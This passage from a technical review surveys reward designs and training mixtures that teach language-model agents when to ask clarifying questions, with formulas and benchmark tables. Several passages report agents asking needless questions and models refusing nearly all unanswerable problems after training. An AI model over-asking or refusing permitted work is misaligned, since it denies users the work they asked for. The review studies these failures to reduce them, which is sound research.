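This time L is the number of tokens in the agent's next action. Suppose the agent asks which team should get the report, the simulated user replies "legal", and the agent emails it to legal. If the model gives that action a probability of 0.95 with the reply and 0.25 without it, and the action is a single token, the reward is log 3.8, or 1.34. But the reward would be the same if the simulated user had said "finance" by mistake and the agent had emailed finance, because it doesn't depend on whether the reply is correct.

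Kong and colleagues therefore add this reward to the success reward, with a weight that is adjusted for each group. The weight is σ(−s/T), where s is the standard deviation of the group's success rewards, T is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If all five rollouts fail, s is 0 and the weight is 0.5, so the agent can still learn which questions changed its behaviour. As success varies more within a group, the weight falls towards 0.

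They compared methods on 13 scores from the UserRL environments, ColBench and τ²-Bench. These figures are averages for Qwen2.5-7B, which was the starting point for every method:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.267 |
| UserRL's method | 0.395 |
| RAGEN, the best earlier method | 0.410 |
| InfoPO | 0.455 |
| InfoPO with a fixed weight | 0.400 |
| InfoPO without the success reward | 0.312 |

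Because the base model is the same, the differences are easier to attribute to training than in most such comparisons. But the result for UserRL's method is probably too low, because Kong and colleagues ran it without the warm start that Qian and colleagues consider critical. The clearest improvement was on ColBench's programming tasks, where InfoPO completed 42.6% and the best earlier method completed 35.2%. On τ²-Bench, InfoPO led by only about 1 point. Training with InfoPO took about 1.6 times as long because the program scores each action twice.

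InfoPO also seems to favour specific questions. Among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 58.8% were targeted questions and 12.4% were generic. Generic questions became much more common when Kong and colleagues held the weight constant, so the link to task success helps keep the questions relevant.

### A critic that sees the solution

In SWEET-RL, Zhou and colleagues use the hidden solution more directly. They train a critic, a second model that scores each of the agent's turns. The critic has access to the reference code, while the agent has only the conversation.

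The critic learns from pairs of recorded conversations about the same task, one with a better result than the other. It gives every turn a score, A, and training increases the probability it assigns to the correct ranking:

P(first conversation is better) = σ(β × [sum of A in the first − sum of A in the second])

Here β is a constant. Nobody has to label individual turns. If the better conversation often includes a question about empty lists when the reference code handles them specially, the critic learns to score that question highly. To train the agent, Zhou and colleagues sample 16 replies at each turn, have the critic rank them, and make those in the top half more likely than those in the bottom half. This stage needs no simulated user, because the agent learns from already recorded conversations.

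Starting from Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 22.4% of ColBench's programming tasks off the shelf, they compared several kinds of training:

| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% |
| Comparing whole conversations, with no critic | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL with a critic that can't see the solution | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

The critic is useful only with the hidden solution, since a critic without it did worse than no critic. Training a good critic also takes a lot of data. With 3,000 recorded conversations, SWEET-RL did worse than a method that compares whole conversations, and overtook it only with more data. A critic with the answer may also give a lucky assumption a high score. If the agent assumes an empty list should return zero and the reference code does the same, that turn can score as well as one in which the agent asked.

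### Scoring the questions themselves

Sometimes running the task for every question is too expensive. CLARITI asks all its questions before a separate coding agent starts work, and that agent may take 30 steps to attempt a fix. Vijayvargiya and colleagues decided against using its success as the reward, partly because of the computing cost and partly because success doesn't reveal which question helped. Instead, a language-model judge scores each set of questions on four properties:

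- Non-redundancy: the share of questions that the shortened issue doesn't already answer.
- Diversity: the share that aren't similar to each other or to questions about other issues.
- Answerability: the share that the full issue answers.
- Relevance: how much each question's category of information usually affects success. Error messages have a weight of 0.34, for example, and external references 0.065.

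The reward is the average of the four scores, but a set of questions that falls below the threshold on one property gets no score for that property or the ones after it. This order prevents the model from scoring well by asking for facts it already has. Without the redundancy check, it could easily do so, because any question the shortened issue answers can also be answered from the full one.

On 250 software issues, with the same off-the-shelf coding agent throughout, the results were:

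| Who asks the questions | Issues fixed | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI, warm start only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5, off the shelf | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent has the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI has 8 billion parameters and a very different base model from GPT-5, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Their success differed by only three issues, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. The ablations use the same base model and suggest that answerability matters most. Vijayvargiya and colleagues explain this by saying that unanswerable questions clutter the coding agent's context, but that doesn't fit their own figures very well. Only 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, which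 leaves about 1.9 unanswerable ones per issue, more than the 1.6 for the version without the answerability reward.

If the builder has a list of blockers, the reward can be more precise. Trinh and colleagues' Ask-F1 combines precision, P, the share of the agent's questions that address a blocker, with recall, R, the share of blockers that its questions resolve:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Consider a task with four blockers:

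| What the agent does | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks 16 questions and resolves all four | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Asks one good question and stops | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Asks four questions and resolves three | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Averaging precision and recall would give the first two agents 0.625, which is too high for an agent that asks about everything. But Ask-F1 treats all blockers as equally important. It also doesn't work on complete tasks, which have no blockers, because recall would be 0 divided by 0. Those tasks need a separate penalty for asking.

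*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives the model up to 1 point for writing its reasoning and its question in the required format. A language-model judge then rates the question on qualities such as relevance, clarity and specificity. The reward uses neither task success nor a list of missing facts. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with about 25,000 synthetic conversations about tasks such as booking hotels and restaurants. Its success rate rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8.

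Reinforcement learning may not have produced most of that gain. The same model scored 45.7% when it was trained, without reinforcement learning, to prefer successful conversations with questions over failed ones without them. The difference from the reinforcement learning result is well within the margin of error. Acikgoz and colleagues also acknowledge that their reward does not penalize unnecessary questions.

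Deng and colleagues' judge-based reward did much worse, but this is compatible with SpeakRL's result. Their reward matched information gain on retail tasks, which were like those in training, but failed on the unfamiliar airline tasks. SpeakRL's test conversations came from the same collection as its training data. A judge can probably recognise what a good question looks like in a familiar setting, but that doesn't show that the model has learned to find out what it needs in a new one.

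### Telling the agent what a question costs

A fixed question penalty produces an agent with one fixed level of caution. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, instead put the cost in the prompt and vary it during training:

reward = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the answer)

The agent can guess, ask, or give separate answers for several readings of the request. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, with a penalty of 0, 2 or 20 for each question (α) and 0.1, 0.7 or 5 for each word (β). On ambiguous PACIFIC questions, off-the-shelf Gemma 2 9B scored 52.3 when it always answered directly and 62.7 when it always asked first. That 10.4-point gain justifies asking when α is 2 but not when it is 20. On clear questions, asking first lowered the score from 71.5 to 68.9, so the model shouldn't ask even when α is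 0.

Berant and colleagues' training method also deals with lucky guesses. For each request and pair of penalties, they sample many conversations and group them by strategy, such as asking and then answering. They average each strategy's reward over all readings of the request and fine-tune the model on good examples of the best strategy. For example, a question about a university's basketball championships could mean the men's or the women's team, so always answering for the men gets credit for only one of the two readings.

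The trained model asked less as the penalty for asking rose, including at penalties it hadn't seen in training. The off-the-shelf model didn't adjust properly, and on one of the two datasets it asked more as the penalty rose. On ambiguous PACIFIC questions, the trained model's average reward was 54.3, compared with 45.5 for always asking and 42.4 for never asking.

Li and colleagues report an F1 of 0.795 for CIGAsk and 0.726 for Berant and colleagues' method. The base models differ, so they also trained CIGAsk on Gemma 2 9B, where it scored 0.774. The test questions differ too. Half of Berant and colleagues' were ambiguous, compared with about 16% of Li and colleagues', and clear questions are easier. Reweighting Berant and colleagues' scores to 16% ambiguous gives 0.16 × 65.7 + 0.84 × 79.5 = 77.3, or 0.773, practically the same as CIGAsk's 0.774 on Gemma 2 9B. Berant and colleagues' figures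 also include settings that deduct 20 points for a question, where the model is right not to ask. There is therefore little evidence that either method gives better answers.

### What the builder has to know

These rewards differ in how much they require the builder to know about each task:

| Reward | What it needs for each task |
|---|---|
| Task success | A way to check the result |
| Deng and colleagues' information gain | A full description of the user's goal |
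| CIGAsk's information gain | The correct answer |
| CIGAsk's bonus | A label, ambiguous or clear |
| InfoPO's information reward | Only the user's reply |
| SWEET-RL's critic | A reference solution, and a result for each recorded conversation |
| CLARITI's four scores | The full version of the request |
| Ask-F1 | A list of blockers |
| SpeakRL's question rating | Only a judge model |
| Question cost | Only a number chosen by the builder |

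Three of these rewards can score a question without hidden facts: InfoPO's information reward, a judge's rating and a penalty for asking. None is reliable alone. InfoPO did much worse without the success reward, a model trained on a judge's ratings failed on unfamiliar tasks, and an agent that is only penalized for questions will stop asking them.

Supplying the missing facts for a constructed task takes almost no extra work, because the builder already needs them for the simulated user and the grader. Labels are also easy to get, since the builder knows which prompts have lost a detail, but they can be wrong. If the agent can find the detail in a file, CIGAsk's bonus still deducts 0.3 for not asking, while a success reward is the same whether the agent finds the file or asks the user. A builder should therefore use labels only for tasks that have passed the necessity test.

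Conversations with real users rarely come with a complete goal or a list of blockers. A builder could sometimes reconstruct the goal from what the user finally accepted and use it to score the agent's questions. But GRPO has to compare several questions at the same point in the conversation, and the record doesn't contain the user's answers to questions the agent never asked. The builder would have to simulate those answers using only what came up in the original conversation.

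For a constructed task, rewarding success with a small penalty for each question is the most sensible starting point, because it depends least on anyone's opinion of what makes a good question. If every attempt fails in most groups, the builder can add a warm start or an information-gain reward with a frozen scorer. An agent can earn the information-gain reward without completing the task, so that reward's weight should fall as successes become more common.

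## How many complete tasks should the training set contain?

An agent that trains only on incomplete tasks can learn to ask every time. Huang and colleagues showed this with CRITIC-math, their set of mathematics problems that lack a premise or a goal. They trained separate versions of Qwen3-8B-Base on complete problems, incomplete problems, and a nearly even mixture, using supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The table gives results on test problems from MATH 500.

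| Training problems | Asks when a premise is missing | Asks when the goal is missing | Asks when nothing is missing | Complete problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete only | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 73.3% |
| Incomplete only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Mixture | 78.4% | 94.9% | 4.1% | 73.4% |

Every response in the incomplete-only set contained a clarifying question, so the model trained on it had no examples of answering directly. The mixed model solved as many complete problems as the model trained only on complete problems. Its false-ask rate rose to 13.2% on complete problems from Omni-MATH, a harder collection, possibly because it misclassified some difficult problems as incomplete.

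Reinforcement learning has the same weakness for a different reason: an unnecessary question can only lose reward on a task that didn't need one. Let f be the share of incomplete tasks, c the penalty for a question and p the chance of guessing correctly, and suppose the agent always succeeds when it has all the facts. Its average reward is then:

- 1 − c if it always asks
- 1 − f(1 − p) if it never asks
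- 1 − fc if it asks only when something is missing

Asking only when a task is incomplete earns (1 − f)c more on average than always asking, where f is the fraction of tasks that are incomplete and c is the penalty for asking. With c = 0.1, the difference is 0.05 when half the tasks are incomplete, 0.01 when 90% are, and zero when all of them are. It is also zero when c = 0, so adding complete tasks won't discourage needless questions unless asking is penalized.

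### Between the extremes

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared different shares of incomplete problems in reinforcement learning. Its method, ACA-RL, rewards several kinds of response to an incomplete problem, because asking isn't the only useful one. In one such problem from CRITIC-math, a user wants to know how many 60-centimetre tiles to buy for a living room 6 metres long, but doesn't give the width.

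| Response | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "How wide is the room?" | 1.0 |
| Answer conditionally | 10 tiles for every 60 cm of width | 0.6 |
| Abstain | The length alone isn't enough to tell | 0.3 |
| State an assumption | 100 tiles, if the room is square | −0.3 |
| Assume silently | 100 tiles | −1.0 |

When Huang and colleagues gave this question to off-the-shelf models, o3-mini asked for the width, while Qwen3 assumed a square room and answered 100.

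In the main experiments, about 30% of the training problems were incomplete. A language model made the incomplete problems by laying out each complete problem as a graph of reasoning steps, picking a condition on the path to the answer, and removing or altering it. A second check discarded problems that were still answerable, leaving 120,000 incomplete problems.

Tong and colleagues tested the trained models on 274 new incomplete problems, with a score that averages over the kinds of response. Reinforcement learning on complete problems only lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 22.8 to 8.7. The model scored 48.7 when the reward favoured "I don't know" and 51.7 with ACA-RL. This 3-point lead is weak evidence for ACA-RL, because the test ranks responses in the same order as ACA-RL's reward. The lead was larger for Qwen3-14B, at 57.2 against 49.4. Abstentions appeared early in training, and questions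 and conditional answers later replaced some of them.

Nobody answers the questions in ACA-RL, so a question earns 1.0 whether or not the reply would have helped. The ranking is also debatable, because a user who knows the width can finish the calculation from "10 tiles for every 60 cm" without another exchange, and might prefer that to a question.

For the comparison of shares, they trained on 10,000 problems for 100 steps:

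| Incomplete problems in training | Score on incomplete problems | GSM8K (school mathematics) | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1% | 52.6% |

Raising the share of incomplete problems from 10% to 30% improved scores on incomplete problems by 15.5 points and lowered scores on each of the others by about 2.5. Raising it to 50% added another 9.4 points but lost about 8, a much worse trade-off. Part of that loss may come from training on fewer complete problems, since the total stayed at 10,000. Adding incomplete problems without removing complete ones might reduce the loss.

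Studies of refusal, where the model only has to decline, give some support for a share in this range. In *FinRAG-12B* (2026), a question-answering model for banks performed best when 22% of its training examples were unanswerable. Above 26%, the model declined too many questions it could have answered.

But the same share can affect models very differently. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) replaced 10% of the reinforcement-learning problems with unanswerable ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 90% of new unanswerable problems, compared with 2% after ordinary training, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went only from 0% to 1%. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a search agent trained from scratch with some unanswerable questions refused 52.2% of the time, while one with a supervised warm start kept answering questions that had no answer. Adding a reward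 of just 0.05 for refusing raised the refusal rate of the agent trained from scratch to 99.9%. The starting model and the reward can therefore matter more than the mixture, so 20–30% is only a starting point.

### Which questions turn out to be warranted?

Even after training, the share of incomplete requests determines how an agent's questions come across to users. Let π be that share, r the ask rate and e the false-ask rate. If the agent asks at most once per request, the proportion of its questions that are warranted is

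πr / (πr + (1 − π)e)

CIGAsk, the method of Li and colleagues, produced a Qwen model that asked a clarifying question on 87.3% of ambiguous queries and 26.0% of clear ones. About 16% of the queries in PACIFIC, its financial dataset, are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 queries with that mix, the model would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so only 39% of its questions would be warranted. If 79% of the queries were ambiguous, as in AmbigNQ, another of their datasets, 93% of its questions would be warranted. The 93% is only an illustration because it assumes the same two rates would hold on different data. They might not, since the same model asked on only 5.6% of questions from one trivia set and 9.4% from another.

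Li and colleagues also trained a Gemma model with the same method. It asked on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and 3.1% of clear ones. Applying both models' PACIFIC rates to other shares gives:

| Share of ambiguous requests | Warranted questions, Qwen version | Warranted questions, Gemma version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 58% |
| 16% | 39% | 83% |
| 50% | 77% | 96% |
| 79% | 93% | 99% |

The Gemma version misses slightly more of the ambiguous queries than the Qwen version, but it would annoy users far less where most requests are clear. If 5% of requests are ambiguous, raising the Qwen version's ask rate on them to 100% would increase the share of its questions that are warranted only from 15% to 17%. Cutting its false-ask rate to 3.1% would increase that share to 60%.

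Training on a larger share of complete tasks doesn't guarantee a low false-ask rate. In PACIFIC, 84% of the queries are clear, yet the Qwen model trained with CIGAsk still asked questions on a quarter of the clear ones. The CRITIC-math model was trained on an even mixture of complete and incomplete problems, and it asked on 4% of complete MATH 500 problems. The tasks and training methods differ too much to say why, but one possible cause is CIGAsk's bonus, which encourages necessary questions more strongly than it discourages needless ones.

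The training share matters for another reason, which is that it becomes part of the agent's expectations. An ideal agent estimates the probability q that something is missing and asks when c < q(1 − p). If incomplete tasks made up a share f of its training, q is too high for a setting where they are rarer. Bayes' rule gives the correction, in odds:

correct odds = trained odds × [π/(1 − π)] ÷ [f/(1 − f)]

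Suppose half the training tasks are incomplete but only 10% of real requests are. If the agent estimates a 60% chance that a borderline request is missing something, the odds are 1.5. Correcting for the real rate gives odds of 1.5 × 1/9, or about 0.17, which is a probability of 14%. If asking a question carries a penalty of 0.2 and guesses always fail, the agent will ask when it should proceed.

### Why the ask rate alone misleads

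A model that asks about everything has a perfect ask rate, so builders need a measure that also covers complete tasks. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used judgment accuracy, the share of instructions on which the agent asks when something is missing or proceeds when nothing is. They tested it on IN3, a set of vague and clear instructions, with a simulated user and Qwen3-4B as the starting model.

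| Qwen3-4B version | Judgment accuracy |
|---|---|
| Off the shelf | 65.7% |
| After GRPO | 66.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 77.5% |
| After CLEAT | 84.0% |

The CLEAT model asked on 85.6% of the vague instructions. Huang and colleagues report that methods with similar ask rates differed substantially in judgment accuracy. Suppose, for example, that half the instructions are vague and two agents each ask on 85% of those. If one also asks on 20% of the clear instructions and the other on 60%, their judgment accuracies are 82.5% and 62.5%. But judgment accuracy also depends on the mix of clear and vague instructions. An agent that never asks scores 90% on a test where 90% of instructions are clear, so a builder should also report the ask rate and the false-ask rate separately.

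CLEAT estimates the value of asking a particular question at a given point in a conversation, without using labels that mark each task as complete or incomplete. From that point, it runs some rollouts in which the agent asks the question and others in which the agent carries on as it would have anyway. The question's value is the difference in average reward between the two sets. The agent learns from these comparisons, and a small second model learns to predict the value and decides when to ask the user.

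This value changes during training because the agent gets better at using answers and at completing tasks without them. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the second model while the agent trained, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests. A fixed label can go out of date in the same way, and a task that no longer needs a question belongs with the complete tasks.

### What the mixture should vary

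If the complete tasks come from one source and the incomplete ones from another, the agent can tell them apart by topic, length or difficulty. Pairing each incomplete task with a complete version of the same task removes most of these differences. A training set made only of pairs is half incomplete, so a builder who wants 30% incomplete tasks needs 30 pairs and 40 more complete tasks for every 100 tasks in the set.

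The pair can also differ in the files instead of the prompt. For the task "Send the report to the team", one version of the simulated office could contain a note that reports go to legal, and the other could leave it out. The prompts are identical, so the agent has to check the files before it can know whether to ask. Complete tasks of this kind are probably the most valuable ones for an agent with tools. ACA-RL and CRITIC-math have no such tasks, since everything the model can know is in the problem.

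The number of missing items should range from zero to several. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), agents that write database queries often stop asking before they have resolved every gap. Telling them to ask a set number of questions, from two to ten, didn't solve this, because a growing share of the extra questions were unimportant or ones the user couldn't answer. Training can help but is still far from solving the problem. In another test, AskMind, the CLEAT model resolved every missing point in 34.9% of tasks with missing information, compared with 24.0% after GRPO.

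Some tasks should have a gap that the agent can handle without asking a question. One request in the CLEAT training data is for a Python script that reads a spreadsheet file and calculates "the average", without saying of which column. The untrained model wrote a script that always used the first column. The trained model wrote one that let the user choose the column by name, which made the question unnecessary. Stating an assumption can also work when the user can easily correct a draft. ACA-RL deducts 0.3 for any stated assumption, which makes sense for a mathematics problem with one hidden answer but would teach an agent to interrupt people over drafts. For these tasks, the grader has to accept every result that a reasonable user would accept. A small penalty for asking then makes proceeding the better choice.

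A reasonable first mixture of 1,000 tasks would be 300 that need a question, the complete versions of those 300, 200 in which the answer is in a file, 100 in which an assumption or a flexible result is enough, and 100 unrelated complete tasks. Nobody has tested this particular mixture. It keeps the share of tasks that need a question at 30% and varies the reasons why the agent doesn't need to ask in the others.

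### How often do real requests need a question?

There is no good estimate of this share. The closest evidence is in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which uses two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent. In 176 of 203 cases where a researcher reworded a query after seeing an answer, the final version contained information missing from the first. This information concerned the scope of the question in 45% of the 176 cases, technical terms in 37% and preferences in 33%, with some overlap.

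The 87% covers only queries that the researchers reworded, and people mostly reword a query when the first answer disappoints them, so it isn't the share of all requests that need a question. The researchers may also have learned some of the technical terms from that first answer, in which case asking them a question at the start wouldn't have obtained those terms.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which people received a full instruction to convey through a chat, and they conveyed all of it 34% of the time. So people often leave things out, but an agent could have guessed or looked up some of what they omitted. The participants were also paid annotators with somebody else's task.

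A builder can estimate the share of requests that require a question by sampling a product's conversations and counting the requests in which the agent needed a fact it could neither find nor safely guess. If 40 of 400 requests qualify, the share is 10%, give or take 3 percentage points.

Until then, a low false-ask rate is the safer target, because it helps whatever the share turns out to be. The builder can also keep the same mixture of tasks and change the penalty for asking a question. Li and colleagues advise anyone deploying CIGAsk to retune its bonus on their own data. In the earlier example, where half the training tasks but only 10% of real requests are incomplete, a training penalty of 0.69 would lead an ideal agent to the decisions that suit a real penalty of 0.2. Retraining for every new estimate is expensive, so the method of Berant and colleagues, which states the penalty in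 the prompt, is useful. The builder can raise the stated penalty when users complain about needless questions and lower it when the agent guesses too often.

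## Do trained agents detect missing information or react to surface cues?

A trained agent may ask at the right times for either of two reasons. On the detection hypothesis, the agent compares what the task requires with what the prompt and the environment contain, and asks when something it needs is missing. On the cue hypothesis, the agent has learned what incomplete prompts look like in its training set, and asks when a new prompt resembles them. Both kinds of agent do well on new tasks from the same builder, which contain the same surface cues, but their performance differs on tasks written by someone else.

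*DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, includes the request "Move the final report into the Archive folder." The user has two files called final_report.pdf, one in Downloads and one in Documents, and edited both today. An agent that detects missing information finds both files and asks which one the user means. Nothing in the wording suggests a gap, so an agent that reacts to vague wording moves one of the files without asking. If the request were instead "Move the appropriate report into the Archive folder" and there were only one report, the agent that reacts to wording would ask an unnecessary question, while the other would move the report.

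Detecting missing information and reacting to surface cues differ partly in degree. An agent can also learn to ask when two files match a description, but that pattern is too close to the real reason for asking to be fairly called a surface cue. Most trained agents probably use a mixture, so it matters in practice how often they would still ask without the misleading cues.

### Which cues could an agent learn?

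Any feature that goes with missing information in the training set is a candidate:

- Stock phrases. A model that makes prompts vague tends to reuse expressions such as "the appropriate file".
- Length. UserVille's vague requests are much shorter than its precise ones.
- Traces of the rewriting model, such as a formal tone or corrected grammar.
- The question tool. If a builder adds the tool only to incomplete tasks, its presence gives the answer away.
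- Difficulty. Huang and colleagues' mathematics model asked more needless questions about harder problems.

Off-the-shelf agents also seem to ask more when a task is hard. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users with different personalities. The agents asked more often on tasks they also failed when given the original, full request. On information-finding tasks, the rates were 7.5% for those they failed and 2.9% for the others. Agents may confuse difficulty with missing information because being stuck and lacking a fact may put them in a similar state. But a user can't help an agent that is stuck only because the task is hard.

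### Tests that separate the two

The most direct test varies the cue and the missing information independently. For the report example, this takes four versions of one task:

| | One report on the computer | Two matching reports |
|---|---|---|
| "Move the final report" | No question needed | Question needed |
| "Move the appropriate report" | No question needed | Question needed |

An agent that detects gaps asks when information is missing (the right-hand column), and one that relies on wording asks when the request is vaguely worded (the bottom row). Suppose a real agent's ask rate rises from 20% to 60% of rollouts across the top row, and from 50% to 90% across the bottom row. Missing information then adds 40 percentage points in both rows, and vague wording adds 30 in both columns. Many training sets contain only the top-left and bottom-right versions. A test on those two would show a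 rise from 20% to 90%, and a builder might credit all 70 points to detection, including the 30 that come from the wording.

Matched pairs can partly show whether an agent detects missing information or reacts to surface cues. *DelegationBench* has 48 core pairs that each differ in only one stretch of text, plus paraphrases that test whether the agent's decision changes with the wording. However, its pairs concern permission, and its 12 scenarios with missing information serve only as controls. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) has 231 pairs of complete and incomplete requests from BFCL, a tool-use benchmark. The paper reports a manual check of every pair for whether the dialogue stated or implied the withheld value and whether the task needed it. Eight pairs, about 3.5%, were discarded as construction errors. A value that the agent could look up in the environment didn't count as stated, so a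 pair could pass this check even if a careful agent would find the value without asking.

As a baseline, the builder can train a simple text classifier to label prompts as complete or incomplete from their words alone, without access to the files. If it reaches 95% accuracy, an agent that chooses correctly 90% of the time may be relying on wording alone. BERT's near-perfect score on Wang and colleagues' unclear columns raises this concern. High accuracy doesn't prove that the cues are superficial, though, because a classifier can also learn that an email request names no recipient. The classifier's errors help show whether an agent relies on the same cues. If the classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 test prompts, an agent that uses those cues will make mostly the same mistakes on those 100, while an agent that detects gaps should do about as well on them as on the rest.

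A builder can also remove information one way in training and another way in testing, for instance by deleting details in training and replacing them with vague phrases in the test. The agent should ask about as often in the test if it detects missing information, but less often if it has only learned to recognize deletions.

Unlike false signs of missing information, irrelevant look-alike facts test the agent with things it really doesn't know, but learning them can't change what it should do. An agent that has learned that delivery times are often missing will ask about every driver's deadline, while one that has worked out its plan will ask only about the deadlines that affect that plan.

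Probes of a model's hidden states could add to these tests, though they can pick up on surface cues too.

### HiL-Bench's training experiment

Trinh and colleagues make the boldest claim in favour of detection. They trained Qwen3 32B on HiL-Bench and concluded that the model "learns to detect unresolvable uncertainty and act on it" rather than learning domain-specific heuristics for when to ask.

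They trained one copy of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and tested on 30 other tasks from each domain. The method, LoRA, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The agent had the same tools as the off-the-shelf models in the benchmark. Ask-F1, which combines the precision of the questions with the share of blockers they resolve, is a poor training reward because the agent gets it only at the end of a rollout and it doesn't identify which questions were good. Trinh and colleagues therefore used a shaped version:

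reward = 0.3 × (questions that address a new blocker) − 0.1 × (irrelevant or repeated questions) + (share of blockers found)

For a task with four blockers, the two measures compare as follows:

| What the agent does | Ask-F1 | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks one good question and stops | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Asks 16 questions and finds all four blockers | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Asks four questions and finds three | 0.75 | 1.55 |
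| Asks four questions and finds all four | 1.00 | 2.20 |

The first two agents score equally well on Ask-F1, but the shaped reward is clearly higher for the one that asks too much. A question that finds a new blocker earns 0.3 plus 0.25 for coverage, and a miss loses 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward if the question has more than about a 15% chance of success (0.1/0.65). An agent trained this way has good reason to ask whenever something looks slightly unclear.

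On the held-out tasks, training improved the precision of the questions, the share of blockers they resolved and the pass rate. The model trained on database tasks also improved on software tasks, and vice versa, though both gains were smaller than those within a domain. Passing a task adds nothing to the reward, so the higher pass rates suggest that the model used the answers. The test sets are small, and with 30 tasks, a pass rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

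Merely memorising which database terms tend to be undefined can't explain the transfer, because it wouldn't help on software tasks. The blockers also appear in different places. In the database tasks they can be in the question, the table descriptions, the business rules or the data, while in the software tasks they are in the issue or the code. Human annotators wrote all the blockers and couldn't use placeholders, so traces of a rewriting model are a less likely explanation here than for most training sets.

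But the same process produced both domains, so every task has three to five blockers of the same three kinds. Each blocker has one exact answer, the agent always has the question tool, and the same judge decides whether a question should get the answer. A model could therefore learn a policy such as "find about four requirements that lack an exact value, and ask for each value in a separate, narrow question". This policy would transfer between databases and software, and it would raise precision as well as recall. But it would fail on a task with no missing information, because the model would still look for four questions to ask.

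The experiment is better evidence that the model learned something that isn't tied to one domain than that it learned to detect missing information, because cues common to both domains could explain the result equally well. The training set contained no complete tasks, and Trinh and colleagues don't report how often the trained model asks questions when nothing is missing. They could easily measure this, because they already have a version of every task with all the answers supplied. Running the model three times on each of the 60 held-out tasks in that form would take 180 rollouts. If it still averaged about four questions per task, that would be strong evidence against the claim that it detects missing information.

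A harder test would use tasks from a different builder. LHAW's software tasks are a good candidate because a language model removed the details and 35 of the 100 tasks have only benign gaps. Both sets draw on SWE-Bench Pro, so the tester would have to exclude any issue the agent had trained on.

### What off-the-shelf agents respond to

Experiments on off-the-shelf agents show which habits a model is likely to have when training starts, but they can't settle what training teaches. In Pu and colleagues' comparison of removal methods, the wording made a considerable difference. Without a user to ask, Gemini 3 Flash completed 29.6% of the office tasks at least once in three attempts when the detail was deleted, 27.5% when a generic phrase replaced it, and 19.2% when a vague phrase did. The first two rates are too close to distinguish. The drop for vague phrases is about 2.6 standard errors,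 but the variants all come from 13 original tasks, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

These are pass rates, though, not ask rates. They show that the agent guessed worse after reading a vague phrase, but it may have been just as aware of the gap. The result is a reason to mix removal methods in training, because an agent trained only on deletions could learn to notice omissions but miss vague phrases like "the file".

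*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested five off-the-shelf models on matched pairs of data science tasks. In 51 tasks, the agent has to predict a column of a table. To make these tasks ambiguous, the researchers added a decoy column, renamed the target and decoy val_1 and val_2, and asked the agent to predict the "value". The decoy has exactly the same distribution of values as the real target and is usually about as easy to predict, so the agent can't tell from the data which column is meant. In another 61 tasks, the researchers left the data unchanged and replaced the scoring rule with a phrase such as "a standard evaluation procedure for this task".

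When the agents couldn't ask questions, they predicted the wrong column in 39–63% of the first group. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 63% to 24% when it could ask one question. The agents could therefore use an answer, but whether they asked depended heavily on their instructions. Under a permissive prompt, they asked about most of the ambiguous tasks and also about many of the complete ones. A conservative prompt reduced both needless and necessary questions. Under that prompt, GPT-5.4 asked about 0% of the tasks without a scoring rule, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about 5%. No combination of model and prompt worked well on both groups of tasks.

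On the complete column-prediction tasks with the permissive prompt, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's needless questions were about style. On the complete scoring-rule tasks, 85% of Gemini 3 Flash's were requests for things like modelling advice, which the simulated user wasn't allowed to give. The agents also asked for information that was already in the prompt. They asked because they were invited to, and then found something to ask about.

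The best single result in *Ambig-DS* could come from reacting to column names rather than detecting missing information. With the conservative prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 94% of the tasks with two candidate columns and none of the complete versions. But every ambiguous version contains columns called val_1 and val_2, while the complete versions keep their original names, so an agent could score perfectly by asking whenever it saw two columns with meaningless names. Stoisser and colleagues could test for this by adding a third version that keeps both columns but tells the agent to predict val_1, since an agent that still asked would be reacting to the names.

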